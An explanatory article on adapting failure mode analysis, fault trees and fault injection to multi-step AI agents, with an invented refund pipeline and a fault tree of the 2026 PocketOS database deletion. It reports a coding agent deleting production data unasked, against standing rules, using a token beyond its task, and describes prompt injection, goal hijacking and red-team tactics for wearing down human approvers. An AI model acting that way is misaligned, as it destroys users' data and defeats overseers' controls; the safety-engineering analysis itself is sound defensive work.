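# Failure Mode Analysis and Fault Injection for Multi-Step AI Agents

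## The methods and the kind of agent they are applied to

Failure mode analysis means working out, before a system goes into service, how its parts can fail and what each failure would do to the whole. Fault injection is its experimental counterpart, in which engineers cause such failures on purpose and record the effects. Both methods were developed for missiles, aircraft and computers, and the car and aviation industries still rely on them for much of their safety work. Researchers are now trying them on agent pipelines, in which one or more language models choose successive steps, read retrieved documents and call tools until a task ends. A tool is an ordinary program that the model can run, such as a database query or a bank transfer. The differences between such a pipeline and a valve or brake controller may matter, because the methods were developed for parts with drawings, tolerances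 and service histories.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives separate meanings to "fault", "error" and "failure", which overlap in everyday speech. A fault is the cause, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is the wrong behaviour seen from outside the component.

Suppose a programmer at an online shop types a tax rate of 2 per cent for Portugal instead of 23. The mistyped figure is the fault. It lies dormant until someone in Portugal places an order. The program then computes a total that is too low, and that incorrect total in memory is the error. The program fails only when the invoice goes out. If a clerk reviews the totals first and corrects this one, the error never becomes a failure.

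The invoice then reaches the accounts software, where the wrong sum is an external fault and the sequence starts again. Avižienis and colleagues describe this chain generally, with one component's failure becoming a fault for any component that receives its output. They also distinguish failures that come with a warning, such as a crash with an error message, from failures that do not. The Portuguese invoice has the right layout and a believable total, so for the accounts software it is a silent fault, meaning one that produces a well-formed, plausible but wrong value and no error message.

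Two terms vary in meaning between sources, which can mislead readers. In the 2004 taxonomy, a "silent failure" means that a component delivers no output at all. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in the NASA manual *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, use "fault" more broadly, to include a component being in the wrong state at the wrong time even when the component itself works. If a drawbridge opens because its attendant gave the command too early, it has a fault in their sense but has not failed, because it is supposed to open on command.

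### Tables, trees and deliberate breakage

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) produces a table. For each component, the analyst lists the failure modes (the distinct ways it can fail to do its job, such as giving no answer, a late answer or a wrong answer) and traces the effects of each. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) calls for recording the effects at three levels: the item itself, the next assembly up, and the whole system. Many versions add scores so that a team can rank the rows by risk; IBM's *What is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)?* describes the scheme that American and German car industry bodies agreed on in 2019.

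An example from Stamatelatos and colleagues shows how the table can refine an estimate of system failure. Two amplifiers work in parallel, and each has a one in a thousand chance of failing. If every failure of either one brought the system down, the chance of system failure would be at most two in a thousand. But 90 per cent of amplifier failures are "open" failures, which the other amplifier covers. Another 5 per cent are short circuits, which do bring the system down. The last 5 per cent are a mixture of 28 other modes, all of which the analysts count as critical to be safe. Adding up only the critical rows gives two in ten thousand, a tenth of the first figure. The table takes one failure at a time, so it leaves out the case where both amplifiers fail open together. The chance of that is negligible here, about eight in ten million, if the two fail independently.

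Most accounts trace FMEA to the US military. In *History of Risk Assessment*, Rausand and Haugen identify MIL-P-1629, from 1949, as the founding document. In *75 Years of FMEAs*, Barsalou (2024) accepts that date but warns that the literature disagrees about both the date and the inventor, and that some authors credit Ford in 1977. The 1980 military procedure, which descends from the 1949 one, contains the sentence "This standard does not apply to software," which is of some interest for agents.

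Fault tree analysis runs in the opposite direction. The analyst starts from one unwanted event, the top event, and asks what would be necessary and sufficient to produce it, then asks the same of each answer, until the causes are basic enough to stop. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, illustrate this with the "fish doorbell" in Utrecht, an underwater camera at a canal lock. Members of the public who see fish on the live stream can ring a virtual bell, and the lock operator can also watch the stream directly. The top event is that the lock fails to open. It happens if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act. The "or" and the "and" are the gates of the tree:

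lock fails = electricity fails OR (public fails AND operator fails)

The analyst uses the gates to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of basic events that together cause the top event. In this example, the two sets are electricity alone and the combination of public and operator. If a set has only one member, that single failure is enough to cause the top event.

Analysts usually estimate the probability of the top event by adding the probabilities of its minimal cut sets. With invented failure probabilities of 0.001 for the electricity, 0.1 for the public and 0.05 for the operator, the sum is 0.001 + (0.1 × 0.05), or 0.006. The multiplication is valid only if the public and the operator miss the fish for unrelated reasons, but both look through the same camera, which the tree doesn't include as an event. A murky lens would turn the pair into a single point of failure.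 This would be a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate components fail through one shared cause. Stamatelatos and colleagues therefore advise analysts to look for cut sets made up of similar components, since one manufacturing defect could disable every valve of the same type.

Fault tree analysis came out of the Minuteman missile programme. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* dates it to Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1962, while Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs with developing it in about 1961. Boeing then applied it to the whole missile. According to the NASA handbook, that analysis needed only three trees, one each for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch. An early estimate of the chance of getting Apollo astronauts to the moon and back was so low that it discouraged NASA from making such calculations,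 and the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

Fault injection deliberately causes faults in a system to observe their effects, rather than relying on argument to predict them. The usual reason for doing this, given by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *When Messages Go Wrong*, is that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system. The method has no single founding document comparable to MIL-P-1629. Early techniques imitated hardware faults by altering the state of a processor or its memory. Later tools made system calls fail, or dropped and delayed network traffic, and chaos engineering introduced controlled faults into production systems. Some recent tools alter the replies that an agent receives from its language model.

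A planned series of such runs is a fault injection campaign. Its fault model specifies which faults the engineers inject, where, and how long they last. They compare these runs with a fault-free one, called the golden run. At the Utrecht lock, the engineers might take the public website offline for an afternoon and check whether the operator alone still opens the gate, as the tree predicts.

In a project that uses all three methods, the results of each feed into the next. The team takes candidate faults from the FMEA table, such as a camera with a murky picture. They use the fault tree to work out whether each fault is enough by itself to cause the top event or matters only in combination, and so which experiments to run first. They then inject faults to test the prediction, and add any surprise to the table as a new row. Stamatelatos and colleagues state that FMEAs cannot be combined to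 form a fault tree. The table lists single failures, so somebody still has to reason downward from the top event to find the combinations.

### What the car standard asks for

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, meaning safety from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The first edition (ISO, 2011) has ten parts, including Part 4 on the system level, Part 5 on hardware, Part 6 on software and Part 9 on safety analyses. A second edition followed in 2018.

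According to a presentation by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, engineers first define the system and its boundary, identify hazards to the whole vehicle and rate their risk. For each hazard, they set a safety goal with an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the most rigorous. They then carry out a detailed safety analysis, using methods that include FMEA, and use the results to derive safety requirements for the parts.

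The form of the analysis depends on whether the part is hardware or software. *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods*, a guide from the vendor Model Engineering Solutions, recommends qualitative FMEA and qualitative fault trees for software and reserves quantitative methods mainly for hardware. The reason, according to slides from the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, is that software does not fail the way a worn part does and has no failure rate.

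Fault injection appears at all three levels, with a different purpose at each.

- At the hardware level, Part 5 requires engineers to evaluate whether random hardware failures would violate a safety goal. Siemens' *Orchestrating an efficient ISO 26262 fault campaign* describes the usual procedure for a chip design. Engineers inject faults, observe whether the safety mechanisms work, classify each fault by the result, and use the classes to compute the hardware metrics that the standard demands.
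- At the software level, the first edition lists fault injection among the methods for testing a single unit of code. A technical note on the document-sharing site CSDN gives the grades as "recommended" for ASIL A to C and "highly recommended" for ASIL D. Typical injections, in Embitel's *Fault injection testing of safety critical automotive software*, are corrupted variables, mutated code and corrupted processor registers.
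- At the system level, fault injection is "highly recommended" for ASIL C and D, according to *Virtualized Fault Injection Methods in the Context of the ISO 26262 Standard*, a paper from shortly before the first edition came out. The purpose there is to exercise safety measures that normal driving never triggers.

The software and system grades come from the first edition, so a current project should check them against the second. BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety product development at the hardware level* notes that ISO 26262 does not address nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing in it has malfunctioned. This limit on scope matters for learned components.

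### What the aviation standards ask for

DO-178C, the best-known aviation software standard, covers how a team develops and verifies software. It is not where aircraft makers get their FMEAs and fault trees. A U.S. Department of Transportation comparison of six safety standards gives its full title as *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. The standard requires the team to derive tests from written requirements and to measure how much of the code's structure those tests exercise. Some tests use normal inputs, while robustness tests use abnormal ones, such as an out-of-range value, to check that the software responds as it should. A robustness test can look much like fault injection at an interface, but the tester starts from a requirement rather than a list of ways a neighbouring component might fail.

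FMEA and fault trees come from a companion document, ARP4761, the guideline for assessing the safety of civil aircraft systems. The engineering society SAE publishes it and revised it as ARP4761A in 2023. Aviation adopted these methods early. The blog article *History* (2016) traces the guideline back to ARP926, a 1967 SAE document that ARP4761 eventually replaced.

The Design Assurance Level (DAL) links the two documents. The safety assessment rates how severe a function's failure would be, from catastrophic to no effect on safety, and this rating sets a level from A to E for the software concerned. The requirements in DO-178C depend on that level. DAL A is the strictest, whereas the car standard's letters run the other way, with ASIL D the strictest.

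### A refund assistant

To see what these methods would have to work on, take an invented agent pipeline at an online shop. Customers write in to ask for their money back, and the pipeline decides and pays without a human in the ordinary case. It has five components:

- a planning model, which reads the request and chooses each next step;
- a retriever, which searches the shop's policy documents and returns the passages that best match a query;
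- an order-lookup tool, which returns the record for an order number;
- a refund tool, which pays a stated amount back to the customer's card;
- a checking model, which reviews a proposed refund and approves or rejects it.

The harness is the ordinary code around the models that passes messages, runs tool calls, handles retries and stops the agent. In this shop, the harness runs the refund tool only if the checking model has approved the refund, and it sends any task that has not ended after twelve model calls to a member of staff.

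A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The pipeline handles the request as follows.

1. The harness sends the planning model the customer's message, its standing instructions and a description of the available tools.
2. The planning model outputs a search query about damaged goods. The harness runs the retriever, which returns a passage from the current policy: for goods that arrive damaged, the shop refunds the item price, but not the delivery charge, within 30 days of delivery.
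3. The planning model asks for the record of order 4417. The order-lookup tool returns a kettle at $48, a delivery charge of $5, a delivery date 20 days ago and no earlier refund.
4. The planning model proposes a refund of $48 and states its grounds.
5. The harness passes the proposal to the checking model, together with the customer's message, the policy passage and the order record. The checking model approves.
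6. The harness runs the refund tool, which pays $48 and returns a confirmation number.
7. The planning model writes a reply to the customer, and the harness closes the task.

That sequence can serve as a golden run. In a second run, the only change is that the retriever returns a passage from last year's policy at step 2. That policy also refunded the delivery charge, and the old document is still in the collection. The planning model works out $53, the checking model compares $53 with the same old passage and approves, and the refund tool pays it. Every message is well-formed, and no component raises an alarm. The old passage is the fault, the figure of $53 in the planning model's working text is the error, and the payment is the failure.

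### Four assumptions

An engineer who applies FMEA, fault trees and fault injection to this pipeline inherits four assumptions from the systems these methods were developed for.

1. Failure modes can be listed in advance. The Department of Defense states the objective as identifying all modes of failure within a design, and an FMEA table has rows only for the modes that somebody thought of.
2. Components fail independently. Analysts multiply the probabilities within a minimal cut set on this basis, unless they have found a shared cause and given it an event of its own in the tree.
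3. Failure rates are stable. Boeing recommends taking them from the operating histories of similar systems with identical or similar components. The rate may differ between phases of a flight, since an engine fails more often at full power than at idle, but the same part under the same conditions should go on failing about as often as it did before.
4. A correct reference behaviour exists. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as a departure from correct service, the 1980 military procedure has contractors write down for each output what counts as a failure and within what limits, and a fault injection campaign compares each faulted run with a golden run.

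## A failure modes table for an agent pipeline

For an FMEA of the refund assistant, the team records each component's function and failure modes, along with the likely cause of each failure, its effects and what would reveal it. A real table can run to hundreds of rows, but six are enough to show the method.

| Component | Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
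| Retriever | Return the policy now in force | Returns an outdated passage | Last year's policy is still in the collection | Shop pays $53 instead of $48, on every similar request | Checking model, which reads the same old passage |
| Order-lookup tool | Return the order record | Gives no answer within the time limit | Overloaded database | Customer waits while the harness retries | Timeout error in the harness |
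| Refund tool | Pay the approved amount once | Pays twice | Harness retries after a lost confirmation | Shop loses $48 | Nightly comparison with the card company's records |
| Planning model | Propose a refund that the policy allows | Follows an instruction hidden in the customer's message | Unknown | Shop pays out thousands, and anyone who learns the wording can repeat it | Checking model, which reads the same message |
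| Planning model | Tell the customer the outcome | Leaves out the confirmation number | Unknown | Customer writes in again | None until the customer complains |
| Checking model | Reject refunds that the policy excludes | Approves one for goods delivered 40 days ago | Unknown | Shop loses $48 | Monthly audit of a sample |

An engineer could find the first three causes by inspection: an old file, a busy database and a retry rule. The rows for the two models have no comparable cause. Entering "misread the delivery date" as the cause of the late refund would only describe the failure again.

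### Scoring the rows

The traditional way to rank the rows is by risk priority number (RPN), which is severity × occurrence × detection, each scored from 1 to 10. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) describes the usual scales. A severity of 10 can mean danger to a person without warning, and a severity of 1 can mean an effect that nobody notices. Occurrence is high if the cause arises often. Despite the name, a high detection score means that the failure will probably go undetected.

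The shop would need its own severity scale, since a wrong refund doesn't injure anyone. The scores here are invented. The outdated policy gets 7 for severity because the overpayment recurs until someone notices. It gets 4 for occurrence, and 8 for detection because the checking model is given the same wrong text. Its RPN is 7 × 4 × 8 = 224, while the lookup timeout's is 3 × 6 × 2 = 36. The last column below gives a newer rating, Action Priority.

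| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated policy passage | 7 | 4 | 8 | 224 | High |
| Late refund approved | 5 | 4 | 9 | 180 | Medium |
| Confirmation number left out | 3 | 7 | 8 | 168 | Low |
| Hidden instruction followed | 9 | 2 | 7 | 126 | High |
| Order lookup times out | 3 | 6 | 2 | 36 | Low |
| Refund paid twice | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 | Low |

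Ranked by RPN, a missing confirmation number takes priority over an attack that could cost thousands. Critics blame the equal weighting of the three scores. In Barsalou's example, two failure modes have an RPN of 120, but the one scored 10, 6 and 2 threatens someone's life, while the one scored 2, 6 and 10 is barely noticeable. Quality Digest (2020) points out that older practice partly remedied this by requiring attention to any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN.

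A deeper objection is that the scores are ordinal. They rank failure modes, but a severity of 8 is not twice a severity of 4, so the product of the scores has no clear meaning. Suppose the shop renumbers its occurrence grades so that 2 becomes 3. That grade is still the lowest in the table, and the pipeline has not changed, but the hidden instruction now scores 9 × 3 × 7 = 189 and moves above both the missing confirmation number and the late refund.

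The 2019 handbook from AIAG and VDA, the American and German car industry bodies, replaces the RPN with Action Priority. The team looks up its three scores in a table instead of multiplying them, and gets a rating of High, Medium or Low. According to slides by AIAG and VDA (2019), the table covers all 1,000 combinations and gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Barsalou explains that High requires either an improvement or a documented reason why the current controls are enough, Medium means the team should provide one or the other, and Low leaves the choice to the team. The rating sets the priority of action and does not measure the risk itself.

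Barsalou also simulated 10,000 combinations of scores to see how much work each scheme would create. Of these, 5,141 had an RPN of 100 or more, and 3,199 were rated High. Acting on Medium ratings as well as High would have created at least as much work as acting on the RPN threshold. The simulation used every score from 1 to 10 equally often, which real tables don't, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

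Action Priority puts the hidden instruction back near the top, where most people would want it. The rating still depends on the scores the team enters, though, and can change sharply when one of them does. The hidden instruction's occurrence and detection scores both describe how a model behaves, and lowering either occurrence from 2 to 1 or detection from 7 to 4 drops the rating from High to Low.

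### Where the rows can come from

A team can take some of its rows from published work. MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy) lists 14 failure modes that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley identified in recorded runs of multi-agent systems. The modes fall into three groups: faults in the specification or design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification or termination. *LumiMAS* (2025), a paper on monitoring such systems, gives short definitions of several modes, and many of them can be turned directly into rows for the refund assistant.

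"Reasoning-action mismatch", for instance, would be a proposal whose stated reasons support $48 but whose amount field contains $53. "Ignored other agent's input" would be a planning model resubmitting a refund that the checking model has just rejected. "Premature termination" could be the planning model telling the customer that the money is on its way before the refund tool has run. The late refund in the table is a case of "incorrect verification". The advantage of rows like these is that someone has observed the failure, although not in this pipeline.

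Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, produced a longer list of 27 failure modes in April 2025. Bryan, Severi and colleagues call their work, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a failure mode and effects analysis. They interviewed outside developers, consulted teams across the company, reviewed code and threat models, and tried to make existing systems fail. Ten of the failure modes were new with agents, such as one agent impersonating another, and 17 already existed in other AI systems but mattered more in agents. For each mode, they recorded a description, its potential impact and effects, where it was likely to occur, and sample scenarios.

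This list is closer to a set of candidate rows than a finished table, because it doesn't record severity, occurrence or detection scores, which would depend on the particular system. Bryan and colleagues say the list is not exhaustive, and they leave out failures that agents inherit from the underlying model. It also leans towards attacks, with 16 of the 27 modes classed as security failures. For example, it includes deliberate poisoning of a knowledge base, whereas the refund assistant overpays by accident, because nobody deleted an old file.

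Microsoft called the list a first iteration. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven categories after a year of red teaming:

- compromised plugins and other third-party components;
- instructions that redirect an agent's goal without taking over the agent;
- agents that claim permissions they don't have;
- hidden visual content aimed at agents that operate a screen;
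- misleading material planted early in a session;
- abuse of the protocols that connect models to tools;
- disclosure of an agent's own tools and architecture.

Some of the additions reflect changes in the agents rather than gaps in the first analysis. Screen-operating agents moved from research into production during the year, and any FMEA needs new rows when the design changes. Goal hijacking is different, because the original team had covered agent compromise but had not listed this form of it separately. Microsoft also reports that the year's tests confirmed some predictions, falsified others and revealed failure modes that nobody had anticipated, so the original paper analysis was evidently incomplete, even though it was careful and the team had good access.

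Human approval was the weakness that red teamers exploited most consistently. They wore reviewers down with requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. If the shop had staff approve large refunds, it could not assume that this alone justified a good score in the detection column.

### Sorting the alarms of a running system

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) instead used FMEA to decide which alarms from a running system deserve a human's attention. An agent pipeline performed an audit task on 120 synthetic bundles of ten documents each, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. Twenty bundles were clean and 100 contained one planted error. The pipeline also ran on clean versions of those 100, for a total of 220 runs. Rule-based and statistical monitors examined the records of each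 run, and the triage system sorted their findings by four severity levels from a US military safety standard.

The monitors produced 10,453 findings, and the triage sent 243 of them to humans, a 43-fold reduction. But 220 of those 243 arose because the simulator had counted hidden files created by macOS as documents, which made one monitor report missing documents in every run. The other 23 all came from a single monitor that compared how completely each run had extracted the data.

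Boston and colleagues could not use the alarms to tell runs with a planted error from clean ones, because two known defects in the pipeline overwhelmed any other signal. One stage treated every document as an invoice, and another was supposed to compare documents but received none to compare with. The first defect alone accounted for 10,057 findings, which would be one row in an FMEA table. The study shows that monitoring can expose badly connected components early. The reduction in workload doesn't show that the right cases reached a human, since the system detected none of the planted errors.

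The triage also used severity alone. Boston and colleagues had planned to include probability and exposure, but they explain that probability is useful only when a team can estimate how often a failure recurs across versions of the system, and they had only one version. A team filling in the occurrence column before launch would have the same problem, or a worse one.

### Analysing the development process instead

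If a model's failure modes are hard to list, a team can analyse the process that produced the model. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025, published through SAE) adapts the process FMEA that factories use. The rows of its table follow eleven steps of machine learning development, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the deployed model.

At each step, the team uses guide words to identify what could go wrong. For the failure mode "insufficient data preprocessing", the guide word "missing" points to poor handling of missing values as a cause, "incorrect" to wrong scaling, and "too little" to inadequate preparation of the input features. The template pairs each cause with a known good practice, such as a standard procedure for cleaning data. The team then scores the rows for severity, occurrence and detection as usual.

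This avoids part of the difficulty, because people designed the steps and can draw them. A skipped validation step is also easier to find than a bad disposition in a model's weights. But the process table can't link a slip in development to a particular wrong action in service. An unrepresentative test set might conceal a tendency to follow hidden instructions, a weakness with dates, or nothing important.

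The shop also probably bought its models from a vendor that collected the data and did the training, so it can fill in only the later rows. Some of those rows are still valuable. Schmitt and colleagues list being unable to return to an earlier release as a deployment failure, which would matter if a vendor's update made the checking model more lenient.

The 2025 paper left a demonstration of the method to future work. Its follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), describes applications to autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot. It adds a step at the start for defining the problem and analysing hazards to the whole system, and another for constructing the correct answers or reward signals used in training. It also introduces new scoring criteria, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning.

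### What a learned component does to the columns

Filling in the failure mode column depends on knowing how a part works. An engineer can look at the drawing of a valve and see that it may stick open, stick closed or leak. The planning model is completely described by its weights, but nobody can tell from those numbers that it will obey an instruction hidden in a complaint about a kettle, so the team has to rely on what other people have observed.

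New settings often reveal failures that existing lists don't include. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. They added and merged categories until new runs stopped changing the list, which left 20 failure modes. Some involve misrepresentation and leaks between parties, which earlier lists based on cooperating agents had missed. They say their own list is not exhaustive either. The refund assistant would be in this setting if customers sent their own agents to ask for refunds.

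Even in familiar settings, some failures don't fit existing categories well. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three failures observed in forecasting with the categories in MAST. Two fit, but the third, in which a consensus step drew the agents towards a midpoint, has no clear match. An analysis that takes components one at a time can miss such failures. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that interaction between agents can create new failure modes as well as change how often known ones occur.

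The occurrence column has a different weakness, since its scores hold only for the model the team measured. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to diagnostic agents built on three models. Incorrect verification appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs with Gemini-3-Flash, 83 per cent with Kimi-K2 and 94 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B. Among successful runs, the figures were 14, 43 and 50 per cent. A team that switched between these models would have to rescore the row for incorrect verification.

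When a valve changes, the manufacturer announces a new part number and the team reviews the table. A model vendor may update a model without changing its name, and the shop's occurrence scores are then no longer valid. A sensible precaution is to record the exact model version beside each score and repeat the measurements after an update. Rare failures require many tests to measure. If the planning model obeys a hidden instruction once in 10,000 attempts, a few hundred test messages will probably not reveal it, and the difference between an occurrence score of 1 and 2 determines whether that row is rated Low or High.

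Detection is a problem because two of the six rows rely on the checking model to notice the failure, and a third is a failure of the checking model itself. The figures for incorrect verification suggest this kind of check can be weak. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source. The same text may also mislead both models, which would make the second less useful than its separate row implies.

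An audit doesn't improve the score either. The 2019 handbook has a supplement on monitoring during operation, and the corrections in AIAG (2020) give monitoring the worst score, 10, if the response comes too late to prevent the harmful effect. A monthly audit of refunds would score 10 by that rule, because the money has already gone.

### Closing the list at the interface

A team can list a model's failure modes without analyzing what happens inside the model, by considering only what can go wrong with its output. The output can be missing, appear when it isn't wanted, have the wrong value, or come at the wrong time. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* takes a related approach to AI components in products, starting from the failure of a function and using an autonomous driving feature as its case study.

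The planning model's refund proposal can fail in four ways: the model makes no proposal, proposes a refund when none is due, proposes the wrong amount, or makes the proposal too late. Every row in the table above fits one of these four types. The types follow from what an output is, so a new model version cannot add a fifth.

It is also useful for design. The harness could reject any refund larger than the item price in the order record. That rule would stop both the $53 payment and the payment of thousands requested by the hidden instruction, and the team would not need to know why the planning model proposed either amount. The rule is ordinary code, so the team can test it like any other code, but someone must change it whenever the refund policy changes.

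But the closed list is short because "wrong value" covers so much. An extra $5, a refund for the wrong order and a payment of thousands are all wrong values, with different causes, severities and remedies, so the team cannot give that row a single severity or occurrence score. They have to split the row according to which wrong values the model tends to produce, which leaves them with another open-ended list. Amounts of money can at least be divided into too high and too low, but a written reply to a customer has no such scale.

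The four entries also work only if someone can tell what the right output was. If a customer reports that the kettle arrived broken and the shop suspects the customer dropped it, the policy may not settle whether $48 is correct. Multi-step failures are another gap. Microsoft's red teamers succeeded with sequences in which no single step looked clearly wrong, and an interface list, with a row for each output, has no natural place for them.

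## A fault tree for a deleted production database

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Both the founder and the company that hosted the database published accounts, so an analyst can draw the fault tree from documented facts. The case suits a tree better than a table because no single failure would have been enough to cause the loss.

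### What happened

Crane, the founder, published an account a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It was doing a routine task in staging, the test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch.

1. The agent chose to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of disk storage on which the hosting company, Railway, keeps a customer's data.
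2. To do so it needed an API token, a string that lets a program issue commands to Railway. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
3. The agent sent Railway a single delete command with that token. The token gave access to production, and Railway's API ran the command without asking for confirmation.
4. The volume held the production data. Its backups were on the same volume and disappeared with it.

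The newest other backup Crane could restore was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while renters arrived to collect their cars.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's about the command and the token. It adds that users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site, but the deletion had made them look unavailable. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, including some tied to a single project or environment. According to Abdelwahab, the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick, and the easiest route gave more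 access than the work required.

Reports conflict about the date. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Crane calls 23 April the day before the incident, which implies 24 April, the date given on the AI Incident Database's page *Jer Crane*. ChatAI also wrongly reports that the business took 30 hours to restore. Crane had been waiting 30 hours for an answer when the post went up. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab states that the customer got everything back. PocketOS therefore had a three-month gap in its records for about three days, and seems to have lost nothing permanently.

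When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Much of the press coverage quoted this "confession". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself. That caution is justified because a model's later explanation might not describe what produced the command. The fault tree doesn't depend on the confession, since both companies confirm that the agent sent the command.

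### Five events under one gate

The top event is the loss of production data with no current backup that PocketOS can restore. Five basic events lie below it, joined by AND:

loss = decision to delete AND reachable token AND production scope AND no confirmation AND backups on the same volume

This tree has one minimal cut set, which contains all five events. It is minimal because the top event cannot occur if any one of the five is removed. Without the token, the agent cannot send the command. With a token limited to staging, the command fails or destroys only test data. With backups stored elsewhere, PocketOS loses the volume but restores a recent copy.

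| Basic event | A single change that removes it |
|---|---|
| Agent decides to delete | Give the agent no means of running delete commands without a person's approval |
| Token is reachable | Keep long-lived tokens out of files that the agent can read |
| Token covers production | Issue a token for the staging environment only |
| API asks for no confirmation | Require approval by a separate channel, or delay the deletion |
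| Backups share the volume | Keep a current copy under a separate account |

Some of these changes are more dependable than others. PocketOS's written rules and Cursor's instructions to the model already prohibited destructive commands, but the agent deleted the volume anyway. A confirmation prompt helps only if the agent cannot answer it, which is why Crane asks for approval by text message, email or some other separate route. Railway now waits 48 hours before making API deletions final, and it also delays deleting the backups. This protects the customer even after the agent has requested a deletion, provided that someone notices within two days.

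The offsite copy belongs in the tree only if the analyst changes the top event to permanent loss. Permanent loss would also require that Railway be unable to recover the data from its own backups, a sixth event under the AND gate that did not occur.

After the incident, people argued over whether Cursor, Railway or PocketOS had caused it. Caltais and colleagues apply a formal theory of causation to fault trees and prove that when the events of one minimal cut set have occurred, each counts as an actual cause. Under that theory, the agent's decision and the placement of the backups were both causes. The theorem does not determine blame, which depends on what each party could reasonably have been expected to change.

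### Multiplying and adding up

These probabilities for one task are invented, without knowledge of PocketOS's setup: 0.01 that the agent decides to delete, 0.2 that a token is reachable, 0.5 that the token covers production, 0.5 that the API requires no confirmation, and 0.3 that the backups share the volume. If the five events are independent, the probability of a loss is the product of these values, 0.00015, or about one task in 6,700.

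That figure would have been far too low for PocketOS. Only the agent's decision varies from task to task. The other four events are facts about the setup, and at PocketOS all four were already true. Their probabilities were therefore 1, and the chance of loss was the chance that the agent decided to delete, one in 100. The smaller number could be correct as an average over many companies with different setups, but it is wrong for a company where the other four events are already true. A cut set with five events can look safer than it is, so an analyst should check how many of them are already true.

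To combine the independent inputs of an OR gate exactly, the analyst works out the chance that none of them occurs and subtracts it from 1. This matters for agents because a task has many steps, and one bad step may be enough. If each of n steps has the same chance p of a destructive action, then:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.01, an invented figure, the chance of completing 20 steps without a destructive action is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent, which leaves about an 18 per cent chance of at least one. Adding the probabilities, the usual shortcut for rare events, gives 20 per cent, which is close enough. The shortcut fails at 100 steps, where it gives 100 per cent and the exact answer is 63. The risk passes one half at 69 steps. To keep it below 1 per cent over 20 steps, p would have to be about one in 2,000, and measuring a rate that low takes a great many runs.

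The formula assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated, which is doubtful for an agent. If the model wrongly concludes at step 3 that a volume belongs to staging, that conclusion stays in its working text and can mislead every later step, so errors cluster. If the average error rate per step is still 1 per cent, clustering makes a given task less likely to contain any error. In the extreme case, where all 20 steps go wrong together or none does, the chance is 1 per cent instead of 18. But an early mistake may also raise the error rate of later steps, which increases the total number of errors. Some mistakes do no harm because a test or a later step catches them. The 18 per cent figure therefore depends on the formula's assumptions, and a team would have to measure results on whole tasks to find out how far its own agent departs from them.

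### Why the backup didn't count

Before the incident, an analyst might have treated the database and its backup as two separate things that both had to fail. With an invented chance of 0.01 a year for losing each, independence gives 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The general rule for two events is:

P(both lost) = P(data lost) × P(backup lost, given that the data are lost)

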